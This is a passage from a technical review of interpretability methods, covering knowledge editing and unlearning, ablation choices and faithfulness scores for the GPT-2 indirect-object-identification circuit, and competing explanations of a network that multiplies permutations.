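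ROME can also change an answer without removing the old fact. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) trained a single mask on 3,000 edits to make the network prefer the original answers again. The mask sets between 4.5% and 15.3% of an edited layer's weights to zero, depending on the model and method, and it worked on 68 to 82% of edits that it had not been trained on. If ROME and MEMIT had erased the old facts, one mask could hardly have recovered so many that were not in its training data. Holmov and colleagues conclude that the edits write a strong signal that draws too much attention in later layers and overwhelms the original fact. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports that unlearning, which trains a model to forget, similarly tends to create neurons that suppress a fact while leaving the neurons that carry it intact.

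Results from networks with known storage support the same conclusion. Boglioni and colleagues measured how accurately a method's weight changes picked out the weights that held the targeted details, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best existing method they tried, SimNPO, scored 0.515 for email addresses in the smaller model, yet it suppressed the addresses almost as well as a method that was given the locations of the weights to change. The third premise is therefore false when the goal is to change what a model outputs.

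### What "stored" and "edited" could mean

The premise may still hold if "edited" means removed for good. Boglioni and colleagues briefly retrained the models on other people's details, then asked for each forgotten email address 200 times. The method that targeted the right weights leaked the fewest addresses, and SimNPO leaked more. This suggests that location matters for permanent removal, but the evidence is limited because the two methods also had different training objectives and were equally resistant to leaking phone numbers and driver's licences.

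"Stored" is ambiguous in a similar way. "Layer 12 stores this fact" has at least four formal versions:

- Restoring layer 12's activations brings the fact back after the prompt is corrupted.
- Changing layer 12's weights can change the answer.
- Training wrote the fact into layer 12's weights.
- Removing the fact from layer 12 makes it unrecoverable.

Causal tracing tests the first of these and ROME tests the second. SimNPO's results show that the second can be true of weights for which the third is false. Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing answer different questions, and that a failed edit prediction need not invalidate a tracing result. Wang and Veitch add that if "localised" only means that an edit at that location can change the behaviour, any successful edit trivially proves localisation. In the strictest sense, it would mean that only edits at that location can change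 the behaviour, which their results with random heads rule out for truthfulness.

The original prediction still failed, despite the ambiguity. Anyone who used tracing to choose which layer to edit for each fact was assuming a link between the first version and the second, and Hase and colleagues found almost none.

### Choosing a layer in practice

Later work supports choosing a layer for each model instead of for each fact. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, compared editing each fact at its own best layer with editing every fact at one fixed layer. In GPT-2 XL, accuracy on CounterFact was 98.7% with the fixed layer and 100% with the best layer per fact. On WikiBio, a harder dataset, it was 82.6% and 89.0%, and a layer chosen by causal tracing gave 68.9%. Tracing still did better than choosing at random, as one would expect if its averages are informative.

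Researchers differ on whether to use causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026) still uses it to select and justify the layers it edits. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The layers they found by tracing overlapped with the best layers for editing but did not match them exactly, so they chose where to edit by trying the edits.

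## The intervention, the prompts and the score

The failed prediction about where to edit facts depended on an unstated premise about storage. A circuit claim is easier to test directly, but the result still depends on how the researcher disables components, which prompts they use and how they score the outcome. The circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small is a good example because several groups have retested it.

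### The circuit and its 26 heads

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects to make prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small gave the right name ("Mary") a higher logit than the wrong one ("John") on 99.3% of prompts, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

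A simple procedure solves the task: find all the names so far, drop any that appears twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 of the network's 144 attention heads carry out this procedure. They worked backwards from the logits, patching one path at a time to find the heads that fed into those they had already identified.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
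| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the position after it |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal a repeat |
| Induction | 4 | Signal the repeat by another route, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
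| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the copying if someone disables the name movers |

The researchers left the MLPs in place when they tested the circuit. The claim is therefore about which heads matter while every MLP is working. When they knocked out all the MLPs after the first layer, the average logit difference fell to −1.1, so the network preferred the wrong name on average.

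### Three criteria for a circuit

$F(C)$ is the average logit difference when the researcher ablates every head outside the circuit $C$, and $F(M)$ is the average logit difference for the full network. $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without the set of heads $K$. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria.

- Faithfulness: $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small.
- Completeness: $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small for every set $K$ of heads in the circuit.
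- Minimality: for every head in the circuit there is some set $K$ such that, once $K$ is gone, removing the head as well makes a clear difference.

The completeness criterion is meant to detect redundancy. Suppose a network contains two copies of a mechanism and needs only one. A circuit with one copy is perfectly faithful. But if the researcher removes that copy from both the circuit and the network, the circuit stops working, while the network still works because it has the other copy.

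The circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the network's, so it kept 87% of the performance. Every head also passed the minimality test, though some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value. In the completeness test, the gap was small when $K$ was a random set or a whole class of heads, but a search for the worst case found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. This refutes the claim that the 26 heads, as wired in the circuit, account for everything the network's heads do on this task, but not the weaker claim that they account for most of the network's performance.

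Faithfulness alone would have been misleading, because a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without any backup or negative name movers, had a gap of only 0.1 but was incomplete. Testing random sets and whole classes was enough to show this.

### Why removing an important head may change little

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. They knocked out all three name movers to check that they hadn't missed any, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over the copying, and the negative name movers had become less negative.

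Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure this kind of compensation by comparing two numbers. A head's direct effect is what its own output adds to the right answer's logit. If nothing else reacts, ablating the head changes the logit by exactly the change in its direct effect. Any difference is self-repair:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

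The same subtraction works for logit differences. In this invented example, head A copies the name, head B is its backup and head C is a negative name mover.

| Contribution to the logit difference | Intact | A ablated | B ablated | A and B ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | +2.0 | 0 | +2.0 | 0 |
| Head B | +0.2 | +1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Head C | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Everything else | +1.6 | +1.6 | +1.6 | +1.6 |
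| Total | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 1.1 |

Removing A takes away its contribution of 2.0, but the total falls by only 0.4, so self-repair is 1.6. The backup supplies 1.3 of this and head C the other 0.3. Ablating A and B together lowers the total by 1.9. Ablating only A lowers it by 0.4 and ablating only B by 0.2, so the separate ablations alone would suggest that neither matters much.

A researcher who required a drop of at least 1.0 would reject the claim that A matters. The ablation does refute the claim if it means that the network needs A to get the answer right, but the claim is true if it means that A contributes a lot in an ordinary run. Rushing and Nanda similarly ask whether a head is irrelevant, or important but replaceable, when it has a large direct effect but the network fully compensates for its loss.

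Self-repair can occur without a second head that has the same function, because a later component may cancel part of what an earlier one writes. If it cancels 70%, removing the earlier component also removes the cancellation, so the logit falls by 0.3 for every 1.0 that the earlier component had added. Rushing and Nanda found individual MLP neurons that behave like this.

Even the rescaling step before the final matrix can cause self-repair. It divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that grows with the length of the vector. Ablating a head usually shortens the vector, so the divisor falls to $S'$ and everything else counts for more:

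$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$, so more than half of the head's effect seems to have been restored, although no other component's output changed. Rescaling affects the logit difference less. If the difference was 3.56, the same rescaling would add only 0.07. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers.

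Wang and colleagues guessed that networks learn to compensate because of dropout, a training method that disables random parts of the network. But *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) found compensation between layers in language models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) found that in five of seven model families, even when nothing is ablated, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote, and undoes more when the previous layer wrote more. In such a model, ablating a layer also changes the next layer's correction. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so these corrections don't explain its backup heads.

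Whether "backup" describes these heads depends on the prompts. On more varied text, Rushing and Nanda saw them copying names with the name movers still in place. Rushing and Nanda are not very worried that self-repair will hinder finding circuits, because it is usually partial and a few components matter so much more than the rest that they still stand out. That is less reassuring for indirect object identification, where the model kept 95% of the logit difference after losing all three name movers.

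### What zero, mean and resample ablation ask

Suppose a head outputs two numbers. One is always 5 and signals to later layers that a name comes next. The other is +1 for "Mary" and −1 for "John".

| Ablation on a "Mary" prompt | Name comes next | Which name | Question it asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | +1 | |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | Do later layers need anything from this head? |
| Mean | 5 | 0 | Do they need what varies between prompts? |
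| Resample, from a "John" prompt | 5 | −1 | Do they need this prompt's value and not another's? |

Resample ablation is patching with a value from another prompt, often one chosen at random, so it may do more damage than mean ablation.

Mean ablation removes different information depending on which prompts are averaged. Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". Averaging over the original prompts would have preserved the information that one name appears twice, which the circuit is supposed to detect.

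Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) argue in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that there may be no correct circuit until someone chooses an ablation. They studied transformers compiled from short programs, so it is known how each transformer works. In one of them, a connection carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Zeroing the connection destroys this information, so the connection belongs in the circuit. If the connection is instead resampled from another input, the positions it carries don't change, so it can be left out.

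A mismatch between ablations had already produced a misleading failure. Other researchers had compared the results of three automatic circuit-finding methods, all based on resampling, with the circuit that zero ablation requires, and the methods seemed to miss parts of it. When Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on connections and compared all three with the circuit that resampling requires, all three recovered it perfectly.

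Zero ablation and resampling can also disagree about the same neurons in a trained language model. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B questions about capital cities with two possible answers, and selected the 12 neurons whose removal did the most harm. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did nothing. The effect carried over to new questions. But replacing the 12 activations with their values from other questions did almost nothing, because the activations hardly varied, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation from the average of 0.12.

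Zero ablation therefore supports the claim that the model needs these neurons, and resampling counts against the claim that they hold information about Paris. The random-neuron control didn't distinguish the two. The two methods don't always disagree. Yavuz selected other neurons for a different task, answering questions that need two steps of reasoning, and zeroing those neurons did about as much damage as resampling them.

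### How the 87% score moves

Miller and colleagues changed one choice at a time in Wang and colleagues' evaluation of the circuit. The score is the percentage of the network's logit difference that remains after ablating everything outside the circuit.

| Change to the method | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between components, not whole components | Much higher |
| Resample instead of using averages | Lower for whole components, no clear difference for connections |
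| Ablate at every token position, not just those outside the circuit's own positions | Lower |
| Use more three-name prompts for the average | Higher |
| Test prompts where the giver's name comes first, not second | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt and then average | Much higher |

The last change can matter a lot, as an invented example with two prompts shows. Suppose the network's logit differences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the logit differences first gives $2 / 2.25$, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Prompts on which the network's logit difference is close to zero dominate the second calculation, because it divides by that difference.

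The claim specifies connections and token positions, so ablating connections at those positions matches it most closely. The median score on that test was well over 100%, which means the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the network did. A higher percentage is therefore not always a better match. Scores also varied widely between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent, so the average doesn't show that the circuit and the network differ on many prompts.

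The 87% thus depends on both the circuit and the method used to test it. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same combination of methodological choices. Some choices follow from the claim; for example, testing a circuit made of connections means ablating connections. Others depend on what the researcher wants to know. Zero ablation is suitable if they want the circuit to include the components that predict that a name comes next, and mean ablation if they take that prediction as given.

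### Which prompts, and how many

Prompts can hide the difference between two versions of a claim. The S-inhibition heads pass on two signals: which name appeared twice and where it first appeared. The two signals always agree in ordinary prompts. Wang and colleagues wrote prompts that separated them, and patched the heads' outputs from those prompts into ordinary runs. Reversing only the name signal lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77, and reversing only the position signal lowered it to −0.99. A researcher who had varied the names but kept their positions would have missed the stronger signal.

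The behaviour also changes outside the original templates. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that repeated the right answer, such as "Mary had a good day", the network gave the wrong name a higher probability on 23% of prompts. When the sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. This fits a circuit that detects duplicated names. But with "Mary" repeated, the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original analysis doesn't cover. If the circuit scored badly on such prompts, that would limit the claim's scope without refuting it for the original templates.

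Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes defining every score as an average over a stated set of inputs and a stated set of interventions. Changing either set changes the claim. The proposal also makes it possible to calculate how uncertain a score is. For a score between 0 and 1, and a number of runs $n$ fixed in advance, the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true average with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if

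$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

It takes 738 runs to be 95% sure that the measured score is within 0.05 of the true one. With fewer, a circuit that scores 0.78 against a pass mark of 0.80 may have failed by chance. Asiaee also gives wider intervals for researchers who check the results as they go. Asiaee keeps patching recovery scores between 0 and 1 by counting anything above 100% as 100%, which would hide the overshoot that Miller and colleagues found.

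### Controls of the same size

Ablating any 10% of a network will probably hurt its performance, so Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared each circuit with a random set of the same number and types of components. They found the circuits with two automatic methods, for six tasks, including indirect object identification, in five models.

When the components were whole attention heads and MLPs, the circuits were consistent. Typically, 78 to 89% of the circuit for a single example belonged to a set shared across examples of the task. On most tasks, ablating the shared set did more damage than ablating the random set. But the circuits weren't specific to their tasks, since ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than ablating another task's, depending on the method. Circuits made of single neurons were much more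 specific, but only about 4% of a typical example's circuit belonged to the shared set.

The failed specificity test refutes the claim that these components are specific to one task, but not the claim that the task needs them. It is also weak evidence about Wang and colleagues' 26 heads, since most of the overlap between tasks came from MLPs, which they had left out of their circuit. The search method may also have contributed to the failure, because the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped less than one method's circuits for two different tasks.

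A stricter control keeps the location of the ablation as well as its size. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, replaced the output of one block of an image classifier with its average. They then made a change of the same size at the same place, but with its coordinates shuffled so that it was unrelated to what the block had computed. In the smallest MambaVision model, the damage from the real and shuffled changes differed by less than 0.05 percentage points on average. In another classifier, DeiT-Small, real ablations did up to 4.2 points more damage than shuffled changes, so the control can detect a difference.

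Removing all of MambaVision's blocks of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the separate removals added together, far more than shuffled changes did, so the blocks do compute something useful. The failure counts against claims about single blocks, much as the small drop after ablating head A does in the invented example. All of these models classify images, and language models may behave differently.

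### Which circuits pass statistical tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three ideals into tests that give a yes-or-no answer.

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full network should outperform each other about equally often. The researchers allowed the circuit to win on 40 to 60% of prompts.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, how well the rest of the network does on a prompt should be unrelated to how well the full network did.
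- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. For comparison, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and removed connections from those.

The tests covered two compiled circuits and four that researchers had found in trained transformers. The greater-than circuit completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", and the docstring circuit predicts variable names in descriptions of Python code.

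| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object identification | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that does slightly worse than the network on every prompt fails because it never does better, while one whose score is far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the other half passes. Failing is therefore weak evidence against a circuit that is meant to be an approximation. Passing can also be weak evidence for a circuit, because in the equivalence and independence tests a circuit passes unless the data contradict the ideal. With a small sample, almost any circuit would pass, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests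 miss a real fault.

The failure of independence is more informative about indirect object identification. It shows that the rest of the network still carries information relevant to the task, which agrees with the poor worst-case completeness score.

The minimality result is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that every head passed, because the two tests measure different things. Wang and colleagues could first remove other heads, so a backup head passed if it mattered once the name movers were gone. Shi and colleagues removed one connection from an otherwise intact circuit, where a connection looks useless if others can do its job. They could remove about 20% of the connections with little effect on faithfulness, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit.

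The four circuits did better in comparisons with random circuits. The circuits for indirect object identification and greater-than were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the network. Knocking out any of the four did more damage than knocking out a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the network. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the network, only the docstring circuit failed this knockout test.

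One result seems to come from a fault in the intervention. When the knockout patched in values from a matched prompt, knocking out the whole network did less damage than knocking out only the circuit for indirect object identification or greater-than. This did not happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that knockout damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

### A score of 72% that lost to a constant guess

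Whether a percentage counts as good also depends on what 0% stands for. In the experiments with the transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced, the most specific hypothesis recovered 72% of the loss. The researchers later pointed out that the actual loss was 1.22. Since 26% of the sequences were balanced, always giving a 26% probability of "balanced" would have had a loss of

$$-(0.26 \ln 0.26 + 0.74 \ln 0.74) = 0.573$$

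So an explanation credited with most of the network's performance predicted worse than a constant. If the intact network's loss was close to zero, a score of 0% corresponded to a loss of about $1.22 / 0.28 = 4.4$. Confident networks can reach losses this high when their answers no longer match the inputs, because the loss heavily penalises confident mistakes.

The researchers still thought the explanation was meaningful. The swaps had left the network as confident as before but made it wrong more often, and a high loss can come from too much confidence as well as too little information. Suppose half of all inputs are balanced, and a classifier is right on 80% of inputs but always gives its answer a probability of 99.995%. Its loss is 2.0, while a constant guess gets 0.69. Shrinking its logits until every answer has a probability of 80% lowers the loss to 0.50 without changing any answer.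 The researchers expected a similar correction to bring the parenthesis model's loss well below that of a constant guess, but they gave no measurement.

A critic replied that nobody else should be expected to care about such numbers without a very extensive justification. This objection is fair. One way to provide the justification would be to fit the correction on some sequences and test it on others. As things stand, the loss of 1.22 refutes the claim that the explanation preserves the network's probabilities, but leaves open whether it preserves enough information to tell balanced sequences from unbalanced ones.

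### Where each failure points

These results usually narrow down the possible faults without identifying the actual one. If a circuit works for only one name order, for example, the fault lies with the claim when the claim covers both orders, and with the choice of prompts otherwise.

| Result | Main suspect |
|---|---|
| The network still does the task without a set of heads, but the circuit without them does not | The claim that the circuit is complete |
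| Random circuits of the same size are just as faithful | The claim that these components do the work |
| Ablating another task's circuit does as much damage | The claim that the circuit is specific to the task |
| Zeroing does damage, but resampling from varied prompts does not | The claim that the component carries information about the particular prompt |
| Ablating a head changes little, and later contributions rise to make up for it | The intervention, which assumes that nothing else reacts |
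| A shuffled change of the same size does as much damage | The intervention, which may be disruptive wherever it lands |
| The circuit fails only on sentences unlike those it was proposed for | The prompts |
| The result depends on whether percentages are averaged before or after dividing | The score |
| The loss is worse than a constant guess, but rescaling the outputs fixes it | The score |
| The margin of error includes the pass mark | The number of runs |
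| The circuit is slightly worse than the network on every prompt and fails for that reason | The pass mark |

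## Two explanations of one network that multiplies permutations

The retests of the circuit for indirect object identification compared one explanation with the full network or with random circuits. For a much smaller network, two research groups published rival explanations. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the network multiplies matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) copied their setup and concluded in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* that the network sorts permutations into sets called cosets. Both papers passed peer review. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) opens with the dispute as an example of why the field needs better ways to check its claims.

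### The task and the network

A permutation of five elements is one of the 120 ways to rearrange five cards in five places. Carrying out $x$ and then $y$ has the same effect as a single permutation, their product $xy$. The order matters. If $x$ swaps places 1 and 2 and $y$ swaps places 2 and 3, then $xy$ takes the card in place 1 to place 3, but $yx$ takes it to place 2.

The network receives $x$ and $y$ and has to pick their product from the 120 permutations. It trains on 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs and ends up right on nearly all the others too. Between input and output is a single layer of 128 neurons. Each neuron $n$ has three lists of 120 numbers: $l_n$ for the left input, $r_n$ for the right input and $u_n$ for the candidate answers. The logit of a candidate $z$ is

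$$\text{logit}(z) = \sum_{n=1}^{128} u_n(z)\,\text{ReLU}\big(l_n(x) + r_n(y)\big)$$

where ReLU again sets negative numbers to zero. Some versions also add a bias, a number for each candidate that does not depend on the inputs. To explain the network, researchers have to find the pattern in these lists and show why it gives the right answer the highest logit.

### Cosets and representations

A subgroup is a set of permutations in which the product of any two members is also a member. One example is the set of 24 permutations that leave the card in place 1 where it is. Multiplying every member of a subgroup by the same permutation gives a coset. This subgroup has five cosets of 24 permutations each, grouped by where they send the card in place 1. Multiplying from the other side also gives five cosets, but these group the permutations by which card ends up in place 1.

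A representation assigns a square matrix $\rho(x)$ to every permutation $x$ so that $\rho(xy) = \rho(x)\rho(y)$. For permutations of five cards, one example is the five-by-five matrix with a 1 in row $i$, column $k$ if $x$ sends the card in place $i$ to place $k$, and 0 everywhere else. All these matrices leave the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged. Removing that direction leaves four-by-four matrices, called the standard representation. It is irreducible, meaning it does not split into smaller representations.

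Another irreducible representation assigns each permutation a single number, its sign. The sign is +1 for even permutations, which take an even number of swaps, and −1 for odd ones.

### The matrix explanation

According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network works in three steps.

1. It looks up the matrices $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$.
2. It multiplies them to get $\rho(xy)$.
3. For each candidate $z$, it calculates the trace of $\rho(xy)\rho(z^{-1})$, where $z^{-1}$ is the permutation that undoes $z$.

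The trace of a matrix is the sum of the numbers on its diagonal. In the five-by-five grid it is the number of cards that stay where they are, and in the standard representation it is one less. If $z$ is the right answer, $z^{-1}$ undoes $xy$, so all five cards stay in place and the trace in the standard representation is 4. For any other candidate, at least two cards end up in the wrong place, so that trace is at most 2.

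The researchers' main network used the sign and standard representations, whose traces explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Seven neurons were used for the sign representation, 119 for the standard representation, and two were always off. The researchers could recover the matrices $\rho(xy)$ almost exactly from the activations. Removing the part that encodes the standard matrix of the product raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 from giving all 120 answers equal probability. Removing the parts that encode $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$ separately made no difference to the loss.

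They did not work out how the neurons carry out the second step, except for the sign. They wrote that they expected the method to be similar for larger matrices.

### One sign neuron by hand

Take a neuron whose left list is the sign of $x$ and whose right list is minus the sign of $y$.

| $x$ | $y$ | Sum | After ReLU | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | Even |
| Odd | Odd | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 | Even |
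| Even | Odd | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 | Odd |
| Odd | Even | −1 − 1 = −2 | 0 | Odd |

If the neuron is active, the product must be odd. If it is inactive, the product could be either, because ReLU has removed the −2 in the last row. A second neuron with both signs reversed is active in exactly that case. Calling the two outputs $n_1$ and $n_2$,

$$1 - n_1 - n_2 = \text{sign}(x) \times \text{sign}(y) = \text{sign}(xy)$$

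Both explanations fit this calculation. Chughtai and colleagues would describe it as multiplying two one-by-one matrices. The even permutations are also a subgroup with two cosets, the even and the odd permutations, so the neurons can equally be described as computing which coset contains the product. The dispute is therefore about the other neurons.

### The coset explanation

Stander and colleagues describe a neuron that helps determine whether the product sends the card in place 1 to place 5. Its left value depends only on where $x$ sends that card, and its right value only on which card $y$ sends to place 5.

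| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left value, if $x$ sends the card in place 1 here | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Right value, if $y$ sends the card here to place 5 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The two values cancel only if they come from the same column, which means that $x$ takes card 1 to some place and $y$ takes it from there to place 5. Of the 25 combinations, five cancel, ten give a positive sum and ten give a negative one. ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, so 15 combinations give zero and the network again needs a partner neuron with the signs reversed. When either neuron is active, the product does not send card 1 to place 5, and the neuron favours candidates that also don't send it there. Similar neurons for all 25 pairs of starting and finishing places are enough to identify the product.

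To look for this pattern, the researchers trained 128 networks and compared how much each neuron's values varied within the cosets of a subgroup and overall:

$$C_H = \frac{\text{sum of the variances within each coset of } H}{\text{variance over all permutations}}$$

There are only 156 subgroups, so the researchers could try every one. The best subgroup gave a ratio below 1 for over 99.2% of neurons, in these networks and in 100 others trained on permutations of six elements. In the vast majority of those cases, the ratio was below 0.000001. When the researchers removed the neurons that didn't fit any subgroup, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 networks.

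### Evidence that fits both

Much of the evidence that the network uses matrices would also be expected if it used cosets. For example, the permutations that send card $i$ to place $k$ form a coset. The number of such cosets that contain both $xy$ and a candidate $z$ is the number of cards that the two permutations send to the same place, which is one more than the trace in the standard representation. Stander and colleagues point out more generally that the logits of a network that counts shared cosets will correlate with the traces.

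A researcher could also recover the matrices from a network that tracked only cosets, because arranging the 25 facts about which card goes where in a five-by-five grid gives the matrix of the product.

Stander and colleagues could not replicate two of the earlier findings. Apart from the sign, they found no evidence that the network looks up matrices or multiplies them. They also listed observations that the matrix explanation does not predict, mainly that neurons have constant values on cosets. Chughtai and colleagues had seen a hint of this when they plotted the embeddings, which clustered by the cosets of a 12-member subgroup, but they were unsure whether the clustering meant anything.

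### The interventions and a control

Stander and colleagues then tested the coset explanation by changing the networks, and the following predictions all came true. Swapping the left and right lists should ruin the answers, because the two lists track different cosets. Reversing the sign of one list should stop the values from cancelling, while reversing both should do no harm. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help, because each neuron would then be zero only when the product is in its coset. Noise that pushes the sums up should do more damage than noise that pushes them down, because ReLU sets negative sums to zero.

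*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) repeated the interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the only subgroups are the whole group and the one containing just zero, so these networks cannot use cosets in the way Stander and colleagues describe.

| Change | Permutations: accuracy | Permutations: loss | Modulo 53: accuracy | Modulo 53: loss |
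|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.55% | 0.0711 |
| Swap the left and right lists | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Reverse the sign of the left list | 0% | 22.39 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.69% | 0.0663 |
| Absolute value instead of ReLU | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
| Noise with an average of +1 | 88% | 0.029 | 49.80% | 1.79 |
| Noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.17% | 0.780 |

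The modulo-53 networks had a higher baseline loss because they had trained for less time, but every large effect goes in the same direction. The interventions could have refuted the coset explanation and didn't, but they are weak evidence for it because networks without useful cosets pass them too.

The fall in loss under the absolute value had looked like the most distinctive result, and Stander and colleagues had counted it against the matrix explanation. Wu and colleagues found a simpler cause. ReLU is the average of a number and its absolute value:

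$$\text{ReLU}(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}t + \tfrac{1}{2}|t|$$

In these networks, the contributions from the first half sum to zero across neurons. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value therefore roughly doubles the logits, which makes a network more confident without changing its answers. If the answers are nearly all correct, the loss falls.

The size of the fall is plausible too. When a network is almost certain of the right answer, doubling the logits turns a loss of $L$ into about $L^2/k$, where $k$ is the number of wrong answers tied for second place. Starting from 1.97 × 10⁻⁶, that gives between 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 4 × 10⁻¹², and the measured value lies in this range. (This is only a rough check, because the reported losses are averages over 128 networks.)

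### What both explanations missed

Wu and colleagues found a pattern that links the neurons. In the standard representation, every matrix $\rho(x)$ rearranges the same five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, just as a permutation rearranges five cards. They call a set like this a ρ-set. Taking the dot product of each of the five vectors with a fixed vector $a$ gives five numbers, $v_1$ to $v_5$. The left values in Stander and colleagues' example, 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, are five such numbers.

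In the networks that fit the new explanation, the neurons for all 25 pairs of places use the same five numbers and carry equal weight. The third list, $u_n$, follows from the pair of places too: it is lower for candidates that send the neuron's card to its place than for all the others. For the standard representation, the logit then comes down to

$$\text{logit}(z) = \text{constant} - \sum_{i=1}^{5} \text{ReLU}\big(v_{s_i} - v_{t_i}\big)$$

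$s_i$ is the place to which $x$ sends card $i$, and $t_i$ is the place from which $y$ would move the card to where $z$ puts it. If $z$ is the right answer, $s_i$ and $t_i$ are the same for every card, so nothing is subtracted. If $z$ is wrong and the five numbers are all different, at least one term is positive and the logit is lower. For example, if $z$ differs from the right answer only by swapping two cards, the logit is lower by the difference between two of the five numbers.

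This explains the step that Chughtai and colleagues left open and shows why it matters that the neurons share the same five numbers. If each neuron had its own five numbers, the same mistake could lower a candidate's score more for some inputs than for others, and the right answer might not always score highest.

The new explanation also accounts for why networks learned the standard representation far more often than another one whose matrices are also four-by-four. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to prefer representations with small matrices, which would not explain the difference. Wu and colleagues point out that the smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for the other. A complete set of neurons, one for each pair, therefore takes at least 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the other. Across all the representations, networks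 more often learn those whose smallest ρ-set has fewer vectors.

### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

To test their explanation, Wu and colleagues used it to prove that a network gets at least a certain share of the pairs right. This approach, called compact proofs, comes from earlier work by Gross and colleagues and has four steps.

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
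2. For each pair of inputs, calculate the margin by which the right answer wins in the idealised network.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how far the real network's logits can be from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is too large for those differences to overturn.

Suppose the right answer's logit is 10 above its closest rival's in the idealised network, and no logit in the real network differs from its idealised value by more than 3. At worst, the right answer's logit is 3 lower and the rival's is 3 higher, so the right answer still wins by at least 4. If the limit were 6, the right answer could lose by 2, and the proof could not count that pair as correct even if the real network got it right.

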